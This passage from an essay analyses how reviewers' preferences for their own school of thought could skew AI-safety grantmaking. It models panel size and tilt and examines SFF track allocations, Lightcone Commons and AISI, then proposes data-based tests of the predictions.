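A theorist tends to want an argument that will still hold for systems far more capable than today's, while an experimenter wants a result on a system that exists. Like the two reviewers of Diallo's and Lang's proposals, they could agree on every fact about a project and still grade it several points apart. These groups overlap, since some interpretability researchers use a good deal of mathematics and many people work on more than one approach.

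### What a small panel does to the tilt

The panel tilt between two equally good schools was b(2k/n − 1), where b is the own-school bonus and k of the n reviewers belong to school A. Suppose that the schools are equally large and that a funder draws its reviewers at random. The number k then has a standard deviation of √n/2. The tilt averages zero, and its standard deviation is

(2b/n) × (√n/2) = b/√n

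A bonus of 0.5 therefore gives a standard deviation of 0.25 for four reviewers and 0.10 for 25.

A smaller school may have nobody on the panel. If it makes up a fifth of the field, each reviewer has a 0.8 chance of coming from outside it, so the chance that all n do is 0.8^n.

| Reviewers | Comparable panel | Standard deviation of tilt | Chance that a school with a fifth of the field is missing |
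|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | SFF's Freedom or Fairness Track | 0.29 | 51% |
| 4 | | 0.25 | 41% |
| 6 | SFF's Main Track | 0.20 | 26% |
| 12 | All SFF recommenders together | 0.14 | 7% |
| 25 | A large NIH panel | 0.10 | 0.4% |

The earlier competition, with 40 proposals from each school and 20 grants, can show how such a tilt affects the grants. This time the quality of the proposals varies, with a standard deviation of 1 in each school, and each reviewer's error again has a variance of 2.5. The average score from four reviewers then has a standard deviation of about 1.27 (the square root of 1 + 2.5/4), and the average from 25 reviewers has one of about 1.05.

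A typical tilt of 0.25 on a four-person panel changes the expected split of 20 grants from 10–10 to about 11.2–8.8, while a typical tilt of 0.10 on a 25-person panel changes it to 10.6–9.4. The smaller panel roughly doubles the effect, but at either size the next random panel is as likely to favour B as A. Over ten rounds and 200 grants, chance majorities on four-person panels would typically leave B about four grants above or below its fair share of 100.

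In a lopsided review pool where 80 per cent of the reviewers come from A, the average tilt is 0.5 × (2 × 0.8 − 1) = 0.3, whatever the size of the panel. B can expect 8.5 grants per round with four reviewers but only 8.2 with 25, because a larger panel averages away the reviewers' errors but keeps their shared preference. Over ten rounds B would lose about 15 grants with the small panels and 18 with the large ones. A funder that doubles its panel by inviting more people from the same pool gets more reliable scores but a slightly more lopsided split of the grants.

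The formula assumes that a panel averages its members' scores. EPSRC's panels come close to doing this, but SFF's do not. On a panel of four that averages, one reviewer from B leaves B with a tilt of −0.25. Under SFF's rules, she directs her share of the money to B's best projects, even if the other three think them worthless. A minority school's prospects at SFF depend most on whether anybody who values its work has a seat, and on how far Tallinn relies on that person. The last column of the table is therefore a more useful guide for SFF, although SFF chooses its recommenders rather than drawing them at random.

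When a single manager or programme officer decides, n is 1 and the tilt moves every score half a point up or down. The fund may not notice, because it has no second score for comparison.

### When nobody on the panel knows the school

Contextualization and deference both fail when nobody on the panel knows the proposal's school. A three-person track will quite often have no one who understands agent foundations, for example, and its members cannot learn that school's standards in the time they have. Thirty hours spread over 50 applications is 36 minutes each, which leaves no time for the other 150. If the reviewers all use the same AI summary, they may all miss a detail that only the proposal's school would think important.

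Scores for such proposals are more likely to bunch in the middle than to be low. At the American medical school, the reviewers furthest from a proposal's topic were the most generous. In the earlier example with a cut-off at 7, the expert's 7.4 would have won the strong proposal a grant, but with the outsider's 5.9 the school loses its best project. The panel would see only a decent proposal that fell a little short.

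Under SFF's procedure, lack of knowledge hurts applicants more, because a recommender who has formed no opinion of an applicant gives it no money rather than a middling grade. The new platform goes further. Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger and four-time SFF recommender, explains in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* that he will by default leave out applications outside his core areas of interest. He thinks the change will relieve people who cannot keep 200 applications in their heads. That is sensible for each evaluator, but a school of thought with no evaluator of its own may have nobody who reads its proposals closely.

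SFF's 2025 results appear to fit this pattern. The table shows how much each track recommended, in thousands of dollars, for six recipients who work on the mathematical theory of agents.

| Recipient | Main Track | Freedom Track | Fairness Track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eisenstat Research Program | 251 | 195 | 0 |
| John Wentworth | 108 | 120 | 0 |
| David Lorell | 80 | 110 | 0 |
| James Payor | 105 | 34 | 0 |
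| Agent Foundations Field Network (two projects) | 43 | 161 | 0 |
| Computational Rational Agents Laboratory | 47 | 71 | 0 |
| Total | 634 | 691 | 0 |
| Share of the track's money | 4.2% | 4.9% | 0% |

The Fairness Track gave this school nothing, but it directed only $1.8 million in all. If it had given agent theory the same share as the Main Track did, the six recipients would have had about $76,000 between them, the size of one small grant. Its recommenders were also supposed to pay special attention to projects that use AI to empower disadvantaged people, and a theorem about agents hardly fits that description. One would expect these zeros if nobody on the track knew the school, but also if its recommenders simply did their job.

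The gap between tracks is wider for MIRI and even harder to interpret. The Freedom Track recommended $1,561,000 for it, the Main Track $46,000 and the Fairness Track nothing. But two of the six Main Track recommenders, Soares and Malo Bourgon, run MIRI and presumably stayed out of the decision. The recommenders also take turns, so someone who admires an organisation may recommend nothing for it because a colleague has already funded it. The amounts are therefore not ratings, and a large gap between tracks need not mean that the recommenders disagreed.

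### Strict specialists

Alignment reviewers may well be as strict with work close to their own as the medical school's reviewers were, and the consequences would depend on how the funder combines their opinions.

Where reviewers score proposals on a common scale, as in AISI's competition, topics with a specialist on the panel would get lower scores. Suppose AISI received a proposal on interpretability and one on economic theory, both worth 7, and had an interpretability specialist on its panel but no economist. The specialist would take a point off the interpretability proposal while the economics proposal kept its 7. A funder could therefore favour the topics it understands least.

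Rankings remove this problem if an evaluator stays within one topic. Hale, the ecologist, takes a point off forest studies and adds 0.8 for experiments. If she ranks proposals on every topic, both habits affect the order, and the reef simulation finishes above the forest experiment. If she ranks only forest proposals, they all lose the same point, so the only bias left in the order is the 0.8 she adds for experiments, her own school. Lightcone Commons encourages evaluators to stay within their expertise, so it should suffer less from strict specialists and more from own-school preference.

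Rivalry might also matter more than it did at the medical school, where the applicants were anonymous and mostly junior. In alignment the reviewers often know the applicants, and some run organisations that need money from the same sources. But Mowshowitz reports that the 2026 SFF round had more money and much better opportunities than earlier ones, and several funders expect a surge of donations from employees of AI companies. Reviewers have less reason to hold back a competitor when there is enough money for both.

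### A pool that renews itself

Travis and Collins's claim about the direction of science requires a preference that persists. The evidence from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) is mixed. *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) names six of that year's twelve recommenders. Three of them, Nell Watson, Zvi Mowshowitz and Irene Solaiman, served again in 2025 on the same specialised tracks. None of the three named Main Track recommenders is among the four named for 2025, although the anonymous members in either year could include someone who served in both. The Main Track panel, which is the largest, therefore seems to rotate. But rotation alone does not prevent a persistent preference if the organisers keep inviting people from one circle. Mowshowitz reported in *Zvi's Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF)* that most of the money in the 2021 round went to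 organisations that openly identified with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources.

Applications are also filtered before the recommenders see them. Applicants normally need an advance grant from one of SFF's "speculators", whom Tallinn or an adviser chooses. SFF reassures applicants that more than 95 per cent of the applications its panels evaluated had received one. That figure covers only applications that reached the panels, so it doesn't show how many the speculators turned away or which schools of thought those came from.

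Lightcone Commons may have a more stable pool of evaluators than SFF, because Habryka wants evaluators to stay from round to round, whereas SFF invites a new set each year. Some of the Long-Term Future Fund's managers plan to continue at Lightcone Commons, so some of that fund's judges would remain in the field after it closes. Funders who follow an evaluator increase that evaluator's influence, and they will probably choose people who share their outlook. If the new donors made their money at AI companies, they may find experiments on current models easier to appreciate than theory. This is a guess, but such a preference would affect every evaluator's budget at once.

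Training could strengthen the effect. Fellows who learn to assess grants from one programme officer will probably absorb some of his idea of good research, and some of them may later become grantmakers. In the earlier simulation, a 60 per cent majority grew to 99 per cent in five rounds when the mix of both panellists and proposals shifted in line with the grants. Nobody has shown that the alignment field works this way. The simulation also assumed that the panel averaged its scores, while SFF's method would protect a minority school for as long as somebody who valued its work stayed on the panel.

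### Objections

Some of these funders never promised neutrality. Tallinn publishes his philanthropic priorities, and Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance explains that the funder has moved staff time away from the open call and towards gaps it identifies itself. Donors are entitled to fund the line of work they think is most promising, and doing so is no injustice to applicants from other schools. This answers the complaint about fairness but not Travis and Collins's point about direction, because the money moves between schools in the same way whether or not the donor announced it. Some of the effect may also be unintended. Tallinn may have decided to worry more about extinction than about unemployment, but he is less likely to have decided how many theorists should be among his recommenders, and that number may matter just as much to the theorists.

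Programme staff are not rival researchers with papers to protect and students to place. This removes self-interest as a motive and should make harshness towards competitors rarer, but the other causes of uneven scores remain. A staff member who trained in one school still finds its questions exciting, and has to get technical opinions from outside experts who have schools of their own. *Closing the LTFF* raises the opposite worry, that full-time grantmakers rarely develop deep views of any area and so find it hard to back promising ideas of low status. The Long-Term Future Fund therefore preferred practitioners, who know more but are more likely to belong to a school. Its successor has made the opposite choice, and comparing the two funds' grants might eventually show the drawbacks of each approach.

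An applicant rejected by one funder can also try another. If three funders each drew four reviewers at random, a school of thought that makes up a fifth of the field would be missing from all three panels only 7 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for a single panel. This is probably the best reason to doubt that a tilt in any one funder's reviews has much effect. But the panels are only partly independent. Tallinn pays for SFF's main round and is among the biggest funders of Lightcone Commons, and Mowshowitz evaluates for both. Habryka has worked on SFF and the Long-Term Future Fund as well as his own platform, which has imported applications from three other sources. Shared applications save applicants time and may put their proposals before more evaluators, but they also make it more likely that the same few people will turn a project down everywhere.

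Habryka would reply that the platform is open to funders with very different views, who may bring their own evaluators, and that nobody can block another funder's grant. He describes Tallinn as recruiting people with quite different perspectives and giving them a lot of latitude. Mowshowitz argues that without such a system, new donors would give to safe, well-known organisations through cautious intermediaries that make correlated mistakes. These are good arguments for many small independent budgets over one large committee, but only if the different perspectives include different schools of thought.

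The most general objection is that the evidence comes from other fields. The 0.5-point bonus is an assumption, not an estimate, and the studies behind it concern neuroscience manuscripts, engineering grants and behavioural psychology. Alignment is young, and many of its researchers have changed approach, which should weaken their loyalty to any school. But it has few settled tests of quality that rival schools could agree on, and its members know each other. A commenter on *Closing the LTFF* expected many of the people who allocate the fund's last money to be friends and former colleagues of those who receive it. In so small a field, people who know each other may often belong to the same school. Observers might then disagree about whether a preference is cognitive or cronyism, when it could be both.

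### Records that could test the predictions

SFF probably holds the most useful data. If all twelve recommenders scored their interest in all 200 applications in 2026, the fund has about 2,400 scores, slightly more than the 2,130 from the medical school experiment. Every recommender would have scored the same applications, so application quality would cancel out in comparisons between recommenders from different schools of thought.

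A rough calculation suggests that this would be enough. Suppose each of the two schools supplies six recommenders and 100 proposals, and scores on a ten-point scale scatter as in the earlier example. Suppose also that the recommenders' own-school bonuses average 0.5 points, with a standard deviation of 0.5 between individuals. The estimated average bonus would have a standard error of about 0.16, mostly because there are only twelve recommenders, so a true bonus of 0.5 would be about three standard errors from zero. A bonus of 0.2 would be hard to detect in a single round.

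Somebody could use the same scores to test whether specialists are strict by measuring the intellectual distance between each recommender's work and each application. But recommenders saw the applicants' names, which complicates the test. An interest score may also partly mean "I am the right person to look at this", which would raise the scores for a specialist's own topic and hide any strictness.

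Deference should instead show up when researchers compare an application's curves before and after discussion. They could do this because the software records every edit a recommender makes, according to one of the organisers in his reply to *SFF is very suboptimal*. If the panel defers, the others' curves should move towards the specialist's and all end up reflecting the specialist's harshness or enthusiasm. For proposals from a school with no specialist on the panel, the curves should either stay where they were or follow whoever spoke most confidently.

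Anyone can already use the published results to check whether a school of thought's share of the money rises in years when its members serve, because panels have changed from one round to the next. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) extends the recommendations beyond the money Tallinn provided. It therefore reveals some of the projects just below the funding cutoff, where a small bias would be most likely to change the decision. With one round a year and a handful of named recommenders, comparing rounds could not show much yet.

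AISI could test its early screening by sending a sample of the roughly 700 expressions of interest it rejected to new reviewers whose schools of thought are known, as the Coles did with old NSF proposals. If theorists favoured mostly theory and experimenters mostly experiments, the original decisions would have depended on who read the submissions first. Lightcone Commons could check whether evaluators' rankings differ by school and whether the same evaluators still direct most of the money after several rounds.

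All of these tests require someone to decide which school each reviewer and proposal belongs to. Lee classified the heterodox economists himself, which leaves his counts open to doubt. A funder could avoid this problem by asking reviewers to describe their own approach before they see any applications and having two people from opposing schools label the proposals independently.
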